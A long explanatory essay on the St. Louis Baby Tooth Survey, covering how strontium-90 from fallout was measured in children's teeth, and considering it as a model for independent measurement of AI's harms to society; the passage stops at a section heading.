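# The Baby Tooth Survey as a model for independent measurement of AI harms, and its limits

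## Fallout, hidden exposure and the question for AI

The Baby Tooth Survey was a study of radioactive fallout in St. Louis. Between 1958 and 1970, scientists and volunteers collected about 320,000 baby teeth, and a laboratory measured the strontium-90 in many of them. Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear fission that the body stores in bones and teeth, as it does calcium. Most of what reached people in the 1950s came from open-air nuclear weapons tests. The government agency that knew most about fallout at the time, the Atomic Energy Commission, also made the bombs, and the survey became famous as a case of citizens measuring the hazard for themselves.

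Research on artificial intelligence faces a comparable difficulty. The companies that run AI systems hold most of the records of how people use them, so outsiders who want to know how the systems affect people must look for other evidence. The tooth survey is an attractive model for this work, but it is easy to expect too much of it because the popular version of its history leaves out a good deal.

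The Baby Tooth Survey provided evidence of exposure. It showed that children had taken in strontium-90, but not that any child was ill or would become ill. The survey did not discover strontium-90 in children, since government scientists had already measured it in human bones and in milk. Collecting ran from December 1958 to 1970. Accounts of the survey often mention 1961, but that is only when the first results appeared, in a paper the physician Louise Reiss published in *Science* that November. Accounts also differ on which measurements led to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) is typical in saying that the St. Louis scientists proved their concerns valid and that the teeth won President John F. Kennedy over to the treaty. Environment & Society Portal's *Strontium 90* instead traces the protests behind the treaty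 to a 1957 study of human bone.

### From the test site to the milk

The atmospheric tests had a total yield of about 428 megatons, or roughly 29,000 Hiroshima bombs, according to the review *Migration Behavior of 90Sr in the Soil–Plant System and Phytoremediation*. Very little strontium-90 existed in the first seconds after an explosion, because fission mostly produced krypton-90, a gas that decayed within minutes through rubidium-90 into strontium-90. By then the fireball had cooled and its heavier materials had hardened into particles, so the strontium settled on their surfaces or dissolved in the cloud's water droplets. RAND's *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* (1953), the founding report of the official fallout study, concluded that strontium in this form would be soluble and easy for living things to absorb.

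Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, threw debris into the stratosphere, where it spread around the globe. In *Collecting data on a global scale*, the historian Soraya de Chadarevian (2024) describes the first maps of this fallout, which showed strontium-90 in bands around the earth, with the highest concentrations in the northern hemisphere, far from the Pacific test sites. Rain brought the particles down onto grass and soil. Cows ate the grass, some of the strontium passed into their milk, and children who drank the milk absorbed it into their growing bones. The geochemists Kulp, Eckelmann and Schulert (1957) called this the soil-plant-milk-human chain in *Strontium-90 in man*. Milk supplied about four-fifths of the strontium-90 people took in in the United States, while rice supplied more than two-thirds in Japan.

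Nobody could see, taste or feel any of this. Kulp and colleagues put the worldwide average in human bone in the autumn of 1955 at about 0.12 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium (pCi/g Ca; older papers write micromicrocuries), about a ten-thousandth of the official limit. One picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute, so one strontium-90 atom decayed roughly every four minutes in each gram of bone calcium.

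Scientists worried about how long the exposure lasted. Iodine-131, another product of the tests, loses half its radioactivity in eight days, and caesium-137 leaves the body quickly. Strontium-90 has a half-life of about 29 years and stays in bone, where it irradiates the tissue from within. De Chadarevian notes that animal experiments during the war had linked it to leukaemia and bone cancer. But these cancers can take years to appear, and leukaemia caused by fallout looks like any other leukaemia.

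### What the government had measured, and what it published

The official study, Project Sunshine, began in 1953. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Air Force's Project RAND sponsored it, and the chemist Willard Libby led the early work. Its military purpose was to determine how many nuclear weapons could explode before the world's population carried the maximum permissible amount of strontium-90. RAND calculated that it would take more than 25,000 megatons, but called its assumptions unrealistically simple and mentioned another calculation that gave 800 megatons. That range was too wide to be of much use, so RAND proposed taking field measurements.

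The plan called for 36 samples of human and animal bone, milk, crops, water and soil from each of six regions, ranging from Utah or Idaho to Japan. Human bone mattered most because it accumulates strontium over years and so reflects what a person has absorbed. RAND also asked for a few human teeth, since they would be easier to get than bone if they proved to be useful indicators. The idea behind the St. Louis survey was thus in a classified report five years before the survey began.

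The project had to take bone from the dead, and it was most interested in the young. Wellerstein (2012), in *Bethe on SUNSHINE and Fallout (1954)*, lists some of the first samples: Wisconsin cheese, Long Island clam shells, the bones of two cats, a stillborn baby from Chicago and a rib from "a Harvard man". Later the project obtained the bones of infants from India, Japan, South Africa and South America, mostly without the parents' knowledge or consent. Collectors sometimes pretended to be testing for natural radium. De Chadarevian attributes the data's haphazard quality to this way of collecting samples, which depended on secrecy and on American diplomatic and military contacts.

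The secrecy was partly for technical reasons. Interpreting fallout required knowing how much of each bomb's yield came from fission, and that proportion would have revealed a good deal about the design of the hydrogen bomb. In December 1954 the physicist Hans Bethe nevertheless urged Libby to publish, and suggested a way to present the figures that would protect the design. Bethe expected the results to calm the public. Project Sunshine was therefore more than bad news that officials were hiding, although the commission was still calling fallout harmless after its own earlier study had identified strontium-90 as the greatest danger to human life.

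Publication came in 1956, with deletions, after a 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini had contaminated a large area of the Pacific and alarmed people far beyond it. From then on, the bone measurements appeared in scientific journals. *Strontium-90 in man, II* (Eckelmann, Kulp and Schulert, 1958) reported an average of about 0.7 pCi/g Ca in the skeletons of North American and European children, and about a tenth of that in adults. It also found that levels in bone lagged behind those in food.

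Milk was much easier to sample. The US Public Health Service tested it once a month from 1957 in five areas and from 1958 in ten, according to the product-testing organisation Consumers Union. St. Louis had the highest reading of the first five cities, which alarmed the local dairy industry enough that it asked for further studies. In the larger network, St. Louis ranked high but did not always come first. *Strontium Program* (Hardy and Klein, 1959), compiled for the Atomic Energy Commission, lists Fargo, North Dakota, first in October 1958 with 15.0 picocuries per litre of milk and St. Louis second with 12.2. St. Louis then led with 20.1 in November and 15.6 in December, when New York had 8.8 and 7.9. Over the whole series that *Radionuclides in Milk* analysed, St. Louis had the highest average of the ten areas and Sacramento the lowest.

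The November peak in St. Louis was about a quarter of the 80 picocuries per litre that American radiation experts then recommended as a limit for lifetime exposure through water. St. Louis also ranked first among only ten cities, which doesn't mean it ranked first in the country. When Consumers Union ran its own tests in the summer of 1958, St. Louis was well above average, but several cities were higher, and most of the American cities with high readings were outside the government network.

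Much was public by early 1959. Anyone could buy the commission's quarterly tables of fallout and milk readings for $2.50, though Hardy and Klein stated in them that they had not tried to interpret the data. The design information and parts of the 1953 report remained hidden, as did the way the project had acquired children's bones, which became widely known only decades later. The public figures also came largely from governments that were testing weapons. Even in the first report of the United Nations committee on radiation, in 1958, the United States and Britain had supplied 53% of the material.

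The remaining gap was therefore narrower than in the popular story. Milk readings measured what children drank, and the bones came from a small and irregular supply of bodies. Nobody had followed a large number of living children in one place over many years.

### Exposure, harm and some necessary terms

In 1953, as RAND acknowledged, there was no direct evidence that strontium-90 caused cancer in humans. The permissible limit of one microcurie in the whole body, about five billionths of a gram, was based on a comparison with radium. Scientists knew from animals how the two substances compared, and from exposed patients and workers what radium did to people. The smallest amount of radium in anyone who had developed a bone tumour was 1.2 micrograms. The International Commission on Radiological Protection set the radium limit at about a tenth of that, then estimated the equivalent amount of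 strontium-90. It had adult workers in mind. RAND doubted that the same limit was suitable for children, and observed that a safety margin acceptable for a hundred thousand people might not be acceptable for three billion.

They worried about *diffuse harm*, which is spread so thinly over many people that it shows only in group figures and can't be proved from any single case. If fallout caused ten extra cases of leukaemia in a city that would have had a hundred anyway, no doctor could tell which ten it had caused.

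A *marker of exposure*, such as strontium-90 in a tooth, is a measurable trace showing that a person or group has taken in or been in contact with something. A *marker of effect* is a measurable change in health, skill or behaviour that an exposure may have caused, such as a higher rate of leukaemia among the children with the highest readings. A study can have an exact marker of exposure and no marker of effect, as happened in St. Louis. A marker found in the body is called a *biomarker*. AI leaves no substance in tissue, so the word applies to AI only by analogy.

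A marker becomes informative when compared with a *baseline*, which is its level before the exposure began or the level to expect without it. The organisers in St. Louis were in a hurry to collect the teeth that children were losing in the late 1950s because those teeth had formed before the large hydrogen bomb tests. A *sentinel measurement*, such as the monthly milk tests, is a repeated measurement of a chosen group or material to notice a wider problem early.

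A count of harms also needs a *denominator*, the number of people, uses or conversations in which the harm could have occurred. Fifty complaints about a chatbot would be alarming if it had a thousand users but might mean very little if it had a hundred million. Even a sound rate can mislead because of *confounding*, in which a third factor related to both exposure and outcome creates a false link between them. Suppose people who have just lost a job use chatbots more often and sleep worse. A survey would then find worse sleep among heavy users even if the chatbots had no effect on it.

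It also matters how people are exposed to AI. *Personal exposure* is a person's own use of AI, such as a student having a chatbot write an essay. *Ambient exposure* comes through institutions, media and other people who use AI. If an employer uses AI software to rank CVs, the applicants are exposed even if they have never used a chatbot. Exposure to fallout was almost entirely ambient. Families could change what they drank, but they could not avoid the fallout that came down with the rain.

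### The same problem without a tooth

Children in St. Louis carried a record of their exposure to fallout in their baby teeth, which they could mail to researchers. The fullest record of a person's dealings with a chatbot is on a company's servers, and the company decides who may study it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) describes how, as a result, governments and the public have very little information about how people use AI and what it does to society, so harms could spread without anybody addressing them. The paper also argues that testing a model before release does not fill the gap, because the risks depend on how the system interacts with people and other tools once it is in use.

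Companies have since begun to publish some usage figures, and some laws now require them to report serious incidents, but both can miss slow harms. An incident report requires a specific event that somebody notices. A programmer may gradually lose the ability to find errors without help, or a teenager may come to depend on a chatbot for company, without any such event. The person affected may not notice the change, or may regard it as a convenience. A company could therefore meet every reporting duty without reporting either case.

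Outside measurement could help here, but independence alone does not establish cause. Researchers with no ties to any AI company might test a thousand programmers and find that the heaviest users of AI do worst without it. They still would not know whether AI had weakened those programmers' skills or whether weaker programmers rely on it more.

Writers looking for precedents have mostly turned to pollution, chemicals and epidemiology. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, for example, compares AI with industrial chemicals, asbestos and radiation, and predicts that the people harmed will be nearly impossible to identify individually. No author appears to have applied the tooth survey to AI.

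## How a baby tooth records strontium-90

A baby tooth can show roughly how much strontium-90 was in a child's diet around birth. The crown, the part of the tooth above the gum, takes in strontium along with calcium as it forms. It hardly changes after that, so most of the strontium is still there when the tooth falls out at about age seven.

Strontium-90 passed from fallout to grass and milk, from milk to the mother or the infant, and from the blood into the growing crown of the tooth. The body lets through less strontium than calcium, so scientists had to work out how much less before they could use teeth to estimate the strontium in milk.

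### Kalckar's proposal

The idea of a mass collection came from Herman Kalckar, a Danish biochemist at Johns Hopkins University. In *An International Milk Teeth Radiation Census*, published in *Nature* in August 1958, Kalckar (1958) proposed that the public health agencies of every nation collect milk teeth on a large scale, measure their radioactivity, and record each child's age and the dates when the teeth appeared and fell out. Kalckar declined to give an opinion on weapons tests in the article. *Baby Tooth Survey*, the Committee for Nuclear Information's booklet about the St. Louis collection, quotes Kalckar's reason for studying "the most sensitive section of any population, namely, the children".

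Teeth were also more practical to study than food or bone. The Appendix explains that a Geiger counter could measure radioactivity in food, but not how much of it people absorbed. Bone was scarce, while baby teeth were plentiful and could be collected from living children.

RAND asked for a few teeth in 1953. By 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission's Health and Safety Laboratory (HASL) would have liked to use children's teeth instead of bone, but wanted more data before deciding whether they were a satisfactory substitute. A collection on the scale Kalckar proposed could supply those data, and a citizens' committee in St. Louis started one in December 1958.

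### Why the crown keeps its strontium

The body keeps breaking down and rebuilding bone. Harold Rosenthal, whose laboratory at Washington University's dental school studied the St. Louis teeth, put the turnover of strontium in the vertebrae at up to 8% a year in a later review, *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*. At that rate, a little over half of the strontium present at birth would remain seven years later, mixed with strontium from everything the child had eaten since. A bone sample therefore combines exposure from many years. Adults had low readings in the 1950s because most of their bone had formed before the tests, and only the bone replaced since then contained strontium-90.

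A finished crown has no such turnover. The Finnish dental researcher Inkeri Rytomaa repeated the St. Louis work in *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963*, and explains that the crowns of baby teeth develop and harden in less than a year. Between 5% and 32% of the crown forms before birth, depending on the tooth. The incisors at the front start forming early, so they contain more calcium from the pregnancy, while the second molars at the back form almost entirely after birth. Radioactive decay removes about 15% of the strontium-90 by the age of seven, but that loss is predictable and easy to correct for.

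Roots are less useful because they form later and behave more like bone. Whether a tooth is decayed also matters. Rytomaa cites St. Louis measurements in which sound baby teeth contained 10% to 15% less strontium-90 than decayed ones, so a laboratory that mixed the two could mistake a change in dental health for a change in fallout.

### In the laboratory

Each tooth held very little strontium-90, so laboratories pooled the teeth. The St. Louis survey sent its first pooled lots to Isotopes Incorporated, a commercial laboratory in New Jersey, and the dental school set up its own laboratory. Rytomaa's paper describes the Helsinki procedure in more detail.

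Rytomaa sorted 2,662 teeth by type and year of birth, removed decay and fillings, cut off the roots, and burned the crowns at 600°C for about two days. Rytomaa then ground the ash to powder, dissolved it in hydrochloric acid six grams at a time, and put the liquid in a counter that detected faint flashes of light. The flashes came from radioactive yttrium-90, which forms when strontium-90 decays. To compare samples of different sizes, Rytomaa measured the calcium separately and divided the radioactivity by it, which gave a result in picocuries per gram of calcium (pCi/g Ca).

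The signal was weak. Teeth lost before 1940, which could contain no strontium-90 from bombs, still produced 11.8 counts a minute because of background radiation and electrical noise. A six-gram sample from children born in Helsinki in 1958, with about 2.6 pCi/g Ca, would have added only about five counts a minute. Rytomaa counted each sample for six hours, which reduced the counting error to about 6% for most samples and 10% for the weakest.

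The 2,662 teeth were pooled into only 73 samples, and each result was an average for one type of tooth from one birth year. Families couldn't use the results to learn how much strontium-90 their own children had absorbed. The results also didn't show differences between children whose teeth were in the same sample.

### Rosenthal's equation

Rosenthal found that the strontium level in St. Louis teeth rose in proportion to the level in the city's milk:

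tooth level = K × milk level

Both levels are in pCi/g Ca, and K is a constant for each type of tooth. To explain its size, Rosenthal extended an equation by Louise Reiss that added together what the crown took up before and after birth:

K = X·A·Dm + Y·A′·Dr

X and Y are the shares of the crown that form before and after birth. A converts the level in cow's milk to the level in the mother's whole diet, and A′ does the same for the infant's diet. Dm describes the body's discrimination against strontium for the mother and fetus together, and Dr describes it for the infant. A value of 1 would mean the body treated strontium like calcium. A Dm of 0.18 means the fetus's teeth and bones had 18% of the strontium level in the mother's diet.

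Rosenthal set A at 1.6 for pregnant women, because many other foods contain more strontium per gram of calcium than milk does. Bottle-fed infants consumed little except milk, so A′ was 1.0. With a Dm of 0.18 and a Dr of 0.8, the calculation for an incisor is:

K = 0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.092 + 0.544 = about 0.64

For a second molar, it is:

K = 0.05 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.95 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.014 + 0.760 = about 0.77

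When Rosenthal plotted the teeth against the milk, the slopes were 0.63 and 0.77, very close to the calculated values. But the calculation used a value for Dr that Rosenthal chose rather than measured. There was evidence that infants under 60 days old did not discriminate against strontium and that older infants did to some extent, so Rosenthal picked 0.8 as an intermediate value. K depends almost entirely on this choice. With a Dr of 0.7, K would fall to about 0.57 for incisors and 0.68 for second molars.

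Dm did come from measurements of fetal bone, but those measurements gave only the product of A and Dm. In *Accumulation of Strontium-90 into Human Fetal Teeth and Bone* (1967), Rosenthal, Austin and colleagues found that fetal bone had 0.21 times the strontium level of milk. They took a Dm of 0.13 from earlier work and concluded that A was 1.6. When more samples raised the ratio to 0.28, Rosenthal kept A at 1.6 and concluded that Dm was 0.18. No one could tell from the fetal data alone which of the two factors had been wrong. The uncertainty matters little for baby teeth, since using the 1967 ratio would lower the incisor's K only from 0.64 to 0.61.

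The best argument for the equation is that one value of Dr fits two kinds of teeth. The measured slopes imply a Dr of about 0.79 for incisors and 0.80 for second molars, even though the teeth form at different times. However, Rosenthal used sound incisors and decayed second molars. If decay raised the molars' strontium by as much as the other St. Louis measurements suggest, sound molars would have had a K of about 0.65 to 0.69, which implies a Dr of only about 0.7. Some of the agreement may therefore be coincidence.

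The equation also applied only to children bottle-fed since birth. Reiss's first results showed no appreciable difference between breast-fed and bottle-fed children, but Rosenthal's laboratory later found 25% less strontium-90 in the teeth of breast-fed children. If breast-feeding became more or less common, comparing birth years without knowing how the children were fed could produce a false trend.

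### From teeth back to milk

Rosenthal pointed out that the equation can also be used to estimate the strontium-90 level in milk from the level in teeth. St. Louis incisors from children born in 1958 averaged 3.46 pCi/g Ca. Dividing by 0.63 gives about 5.5 pCi/g Ca for milk.

The Public Health Service's milk tests provide a rough check. HASL lists a first-year average for St. Louis of 7.4 picocuries of strontium-90 and 1.25 grams of calcium per litre, or 5.9 pCi/g Ca. This is close to the estimate from the teeth, but it covers spring 1957 to spring 1958, and milk levels rose steeply afterwards. If the calcium content stayed the same, HASL's readings for January to April 1958 and Hardy and Klein's for October to December average nearly 9 pCi/g Ca. The teeth give the right order of magnitude but seem to understate the 1958 level in milk by about a third.

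The calculation is more accurate at the peak. St. Louis milk averaged about 20 pCi/g Ca in the first half of 1964, which should have produced about 12.6 in incisors and 15.4 in second molars. The highest averages Rosenthal found, for children born in late 1963 and early 1964, were 10.6 in incisors (about 16% below the calculated level) and 14.6 in second molars (about 5% below).

Teeth are more reliable for comparing places, because an error in K affects both places equally. Incisors from children born in California in 1957 had 55% of the St. Louis level, although Rosenthal had only five samples. In the first year of the milk tests, Sacramento's milk contained 51% as much strontium-90 per gram of calcium as St. Louis milk. Someone without milk records could have learned from the teeth that Californian children were taking in about half as much as children in St. Louis.

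### Fetal bone and the six-month lag

Scientists were interested in strontium in teeth mainly because it could indicate how much was in bone. Reiss's 1961 paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, reported that teeth and bones developing in the same environment accumulated strontium-90 and calcium in the same ratio. Rosenthal's laboratory tested this further on third-trimester fetuses supplied by Washington University's medical school and the St. Louis Anatomical Board.

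In 62 samples, the strontium level in the tooth buds averaged 0.99 times the level in the jawbone of the same fetuses. In another 56 comparisons, the level in the thighbone averaged 0.94 times that in the jawbone. The ratios varied from sample to sample by about a fifth, but there was no sign that strontium collected more in one kind of hard tissue than another, so before birth, at least, the level in a tooth fairly represented the level in the skeleton. HASL had warned that stillborn babies' bones were a poor guide to what older children absorbed, since everything in them had come through the mother. That objection applies less to baby teeth because most of the crown forms after birth.

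Average strontium in fetal bone peaked at 6.1 pCi/g Ca in the second half of 1964, about six months after the peak in milk. Rosenthal and colleagues offered two explanations for the delay. A fetus takes some of its calcium from the mother's bones, which contain strontium from earlier years. Mothers also eat cheese, powdered milk and other foods that may have been in storage for months. When the researchers compared each fetus with the milk of six months earlier, the results from years of rising and falling fallout lay close to the same straight line. After 1965, milk levels changed so slowly that the lag no longer mattered.

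This delay may also help explain why the 1958 teeth give too low a figure for strontium-90 in milk, since levels in milk were rising quickly that autumn. But the delay was a finding about mothers, who contributed only a small part of the strontium in a baby tooth.

Rytomaa's results from Helsinki are a useful check on the St. Louis survey because Rytomaa had no part in it and used a different counting method. Strontium-90 in Helsinki teeth rose sharply for children born after the Soviet and American tests of 1961 and 1962, as it did in Finnish milk and bone.

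### What the teeth could not record

The crown of a baby tooth records strontium-90 from only about a year of a child's life, and scientists have to wait several more years for the tooth to fall out. A child born in 1958 would have lost an incisor in about 1965. Testing milk gave a much earlier warning. More seriously, teeth keep no lasting trace of iodine-131, which also reached children through milk and probably caused more cancer than strontium-90.

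In the first year of the government's milk tests, St. Louis milk averaged 275 picocuries of iodine-131 per litre, against 7.4 of strontium-90. Those figures alone don't show which was more dangerous, because the two substances go to different organs and stay there for different lengths of time. Iodine collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999), about a quarter of the iodine-131 a person drinks in milk ends up there. The thyroid weighs about 20 grams in an adult and only about 2 grams in a one-year-old, so the same glass of milk gives the child's thyroid roughly ten times as much radiation per gram as the adult's.

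Most of the iodine-131 decays in the thyroid before the body gets rid of it. Less than 1% remains after 80 days, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Get the Facts about Exposure to I-131 Radiation*. By the time a child loses a baby tooth, more than 300 of the isotope's eight-day half-lives have passed, so a laboratory would find none.

The geneticist Edward Lewis warned of the danger six months after the tooth survey began. He calculated in *Thyroid radiation doses from fallout* (Lewis, 1959) that the thyroids of average American infants and children had probably been receiving about as much radiation from fallout as from natural sources.

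The National Cancer Institute published a full estimate only in 1997. It found that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests had given Americans an average thyroid dose of 2 rad, and about 10 rad for many of those who were under 20 at the time. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and people receive about 0.1 rad a year from natural sources outside the body. Three of the institute's scientists, Simon, Bouville and Land, estimated in American Scientist (2006) that the exposure would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000, in a population that would have had about 400,000 without fallout. They thought fallout had probably raised the risk of thyroid cancer more than that of any other cancer. Thyroid cancer kills fewer than one in ten of those who develop it. They also estimated about 1,800 leukaemia deaths from all types of fallout.

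The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council found the estimate generally reasonable but thought the true number was probably in the lower part of the range, which starts at more than 11,000 cases. Cancer registries had shown little evidence of a widespread increase where doses were highest, and scientists disagreed about whether very small doses cause any cancer.

Strontium-90 suited a tooth survey because it lasted, but how long it lasted does not necessarily reflect how much harm it did. Surveys that rely on lasting markers are biased towards agents that last. Research on AI could have the same bias if outsiders mainly study what is easy to find years later, such as published text, and neglect conversations that nobody kept.

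Without a marker, the National Cancer Institute had to reconstruct the iodine doses decades later. For most tests it relied on sheets of sticky film that had caught fallout at fewer than 100 places nationwide. The film showed only total radioactivity, so the institute had to estimate how much of that was iodine-131, how much fell on pasture, and how much milk people drank. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council considered the national average sound, but they considered the county figures too uncertain to use for telling people their own exposure.

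Individual doses could vary widely. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, scientists measured the radioactivity in people's thyroids directly and found hundredfold differences between children of the same age in the same settlement, mostly because of how much milk they drank. For a girl born in St. George, Utah, in 1951, the American estimate is about 4 rad if she drank no milk, 30 if she drank shop-bought cow's milk and 200 if she drank goat's milk. People who grew up during the tests can use the National Cancer Institute's online calculator, but they have to enter how much milk they drank as children and where it came from, which few can remember exactly.

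## The St. Louis survey and the test ban

The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, which ran the tooth survey, formed in the spring of 1958. Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University, had described the idea for the committee to the chemist Linus Pauling the year before. In a letter that The Appendix quotes, Commoner proposed a local group that would give the public the facts about fallout "so that people can decide for themselves" what the country's policy should be.

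Edna Gellhorn, a former president of the League of Women Voters in St. Louis, organised the founding meeting. There were 185 charter members, including 36 doctors, nine Christian ministers and three rabbis, according to the historian Luke Ritter's entry in the Missouri Encyclopedia. Just over half the members were women, and women volunteers did most of the collecting and cataloguing once the survey began that December.

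### Collecting the teeth

Louise Reiss, an internist at the city health department, directed the survey until 1961. Its target was 50,000 teeth a year. Reiss met the superintendent of every school system in the area, as well as dentists, school librarians and the directors of the YMCA. Schools handed out forms describing the survey, and libraries and drugstores later stocked them. According to the Committee for Nuclear Information's booklet, an early mass distribution through the schools reached virtually every household with children in Greater St. Louis.

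The survey's publicity targeted children as much as parents. Local children's television programmes promoted it, and each child who gave a tooth received a membership card and a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Some children gave up tooth fairy money for the button, and at least one asked for both, writing "that will be fifty cents, keep the teeth". Volunteers also held a "Tooth Round-up" twice a year. In the spring of 1960 the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, and 10,000 teeth came in within a month.

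Even so, the survey seems to have fallen well short of its target. It collected 320,000 teeth over about twelve years, or roughly 27,000 a year.

Parents stated on a form when the child was born, where the mother had lived during pregnancy, where the child had lived as an infant, and whether the child had been breast-fed or bottle-fed. These facts determined which milk had gone into the tooth. If a family had moved from California to St. Louis when the child was two, the crown reflected Californian milk. Volunteers telephoned parents to fill in missing answers. Parents had to remember only about seven years back, which is much easier than what people in their seventies must now recall to use the online iodine calculator.

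### From envelopes to averages

Volunteers put each tooth in a numbered envelope, clipped it to the form, and sent the envelopes and forms in boxes to volunteer dentists. The dentists noted the state of the root and any cavities or fillings. The committee then catalogued the teeth by year at its office, chose some for measurement and stored the rest.

The quality of this work varied. One dentist, J. Findley Smartt, complained that the last three of about a hundred boxes were badly mixed up, with teeth upside down and cards bent or facing backwards. A tooth attached to the wrong card would have ended up in the wrong group. Such random mistakes tend to make birth years look more alike than they were, so they could have hidden part of a rise in strontium-90 but are unlikely to have created one.

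The survey grouped teeth by type, place, date of birth and feeding. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) describes this sorting and stresses the date of birth. The survey needed so many teeth partly because the groups were so narrow. Several thousand teeth might include only a small number of incisors from bottle-fed children born in St. Louis in the second half of 1954, for example.

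The laboratory then pooled the teeth in each group, which gave a good average but hid the differences between children. Suppose the teeth of a hundred children averaged 0.5 pCi/g Ca. The pooled result would be the same whether every child was close to 0.5 or ten were at 3.2 and the other ninety at 0.2.

### The first results

The abstract of *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, Reiss's November 1961 paper, attributes the results to 20,439 teeth collected in the St. Louis area in 1959 and 1960. The survey sent only selected teeth to the laboratory, so the number measured was smaller. The abstract does not give that number separately, and readers could easily mistake 20,439 for it.

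Incisors from children born in 1951 averaged about 0.17 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, compared with about 0.20 for births in 1952 and 0.57 for births in 1954. Alvarez and Mangano quote slightly different figures for bottle-fed children alone, 0.188 for the second half of 1951 and 0.588 for the second half of 1954. In both sets of figures, the average more than tripled in three years.

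These levels were not especially high for the time. Three years earlier, Eckelmann, Kulp and Schulert had reported about 0.7 pCi/g Ca in the skeletons of North American and European children. The results were also dated, since the teeth recorded what babies had absorbed seven to ten years before the paper came out. The paper's main contribution was to show that a city could collect teeth on this scale and that teeth could be measured in place of bone. It also provided a baseline from the early 1950s.

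Alvarez and Mangano connect the rise with the bomb tests in Nevada, which began in January 1951, but the much larger hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific in 1952 and 1954 are at least as likely an explanation. Strontium-90 is identical whichever bomb it comes from, so the teeth could not show which test, or even which country, had contaminated the milk. They did show that nuclear fission was responsible, because strontium-90 has practically no natural source, and few other markers of exposure can be traced so clearly to a single kind of cause.

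### The fiftyfold rise

Rosenthal's laboratory began work in 1961 and continued the series. Its counter was shielded with steel from a First World War battleship. Incisors from St. Louis children averaged 2.19 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium for births in 1956, 2.79 for 1957 and 3.46 for 1958, and reached 10.6 for births in late 1963 and early 1964.

Strontium-90 levels in Finnish baby teeth closely followed the bomb tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, and the two larger powers resumed large-scale testing in 1961. In *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Northern Finland*, Rytomaa (1972) found that levels increased steadily in two areas for children born from 1952 to 1958, did not increase further for births from 1959 to 1961, and rose sharply for births in 1962 and 1963. A gradual change in diet or dental health would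 not easily explain that plateau.

The survey's best-known result is that children born in 1963 had fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. Mangano (2011), in *Incisors in the heartland*, and The Appendix both give this figure, but other accounts give different ones. Ritter mentions a thirtyfold increase since 1951, announced in 1963, while Alvarez and Mangano cite a later paper by Rosenthal for a 20- to 80-fold increase from 1950 to 1963.

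The figures vary so much because the starting level was close to zero. If the 1963 level was 10.6 pCi/g Ca, a fiftyfold rise implies a starting level of about 0.21, while a starting level of 0.1 would make the rise more than a hundredfold. Rosenthal described the levels before 1950 as "negligible", which is reasonable for a baseline but doesn't provide a number for calculating the ratio. The starting level of about 0.21 is close to Reiss's averages for 1951 and 1952.

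Ratios can also obscure how much strontium-90 children absorbed. The level roughly tripled between births in 1951 and 1954, from 0.17 to 0.57 pCi/g Ca, and tripled again between births in 1958 and the peak, from 3.46 to 10.6. The first increase was 0.4 pCi/g Ca and the second was 7.1, almost eighteen times as much.

The "fifty times" figure also does not measure danger. The official limit for adult workers was one microcurie in the whole body, or about 1,000 pCi/g Ca, because an adult's bones contain roughly a kilogram of calcium. At the peak, the average incisor had about 1% of that concentration. This does not prove that the children were safe, since the limit was not set with children in mind. But a reader who hears only "fifty times" would probably imagine a level much closer to the limit.

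The laboratory also measured permanent teeth. The crowns of first bicuspids form between roughly one and six years of age, so their strontium content reflects what children ate after infancy. Rosenthal found a maximum of about 5 pCi/g Ca in them, less than half the peak in baby incisors. Older children absorb less of the strontium in their food, and a crown that takes years to form averages the year of highest exposure with years of lower exposure.

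Strontium-90 levels in teeth and milk fell after the treaty. Children born in 1968 had about half the peak level in their teeth. Milk in St. Louis, which had reached a monthly high of 38 pCi/g Ca in June 1963, dropped quickly until 1967 and then stayed at about 9. Rosenthal concluded that new strontium-90 must still be entering the environment, because the level was falling more slowly than it would from radioactive decay alone. France and China had not signed the treaty and were still testing bombs above ground.

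### St. Louis and other places

The survey received some teeth from elsewhere, which allowed Rosenthal to compare regions. These are the results for incisors from children born in 1957:

| Area | Pooled samples | Strontium-90 (pCi/g Ca) | Share of St. Louis level |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5 | 1.53 | 55% |
| Toronto | 5 | 1.96 | 70% |
| Michigan | 12 | 2.47 | 89% |
| Indianapolis and Chicago | 3 | 2.77 | 99% |
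| St. Louis | 21 | 2.79 | 100% |
| East Texas and New Orleans | 7 | 3.43 | 123% |

The survey was in St. Louis because the committee was based there. The city had the highest average in the government's first milk network, but children near the Gulf of Mexico had absorbed nearly a quarter more strontium-90 than children in St. Louis, a difference well outside the margins of error.

Rosenthal noticed that strontium-90 levels rose from Toronto south to New Orleans, and that the Atomic Energy Commission's measurements of radioactivity in the air showed the same pattern. California does not fit this pattern, since much of the state is at about the same latitude as St. Louis. Its drier climate may be the reason, as rain brought down most of the fallout. Two samples from Japanese children born in 1956 had about as much strontium-90 as the Californian ones. German children born between 1952 and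 1954 had the same average as St. Louis children of that age, 0.45 pCi/g Ca. These comparisons rest on few samples from outside St. Louis, but they all indicate that exposure was widespread and uneven.

### Who was missing

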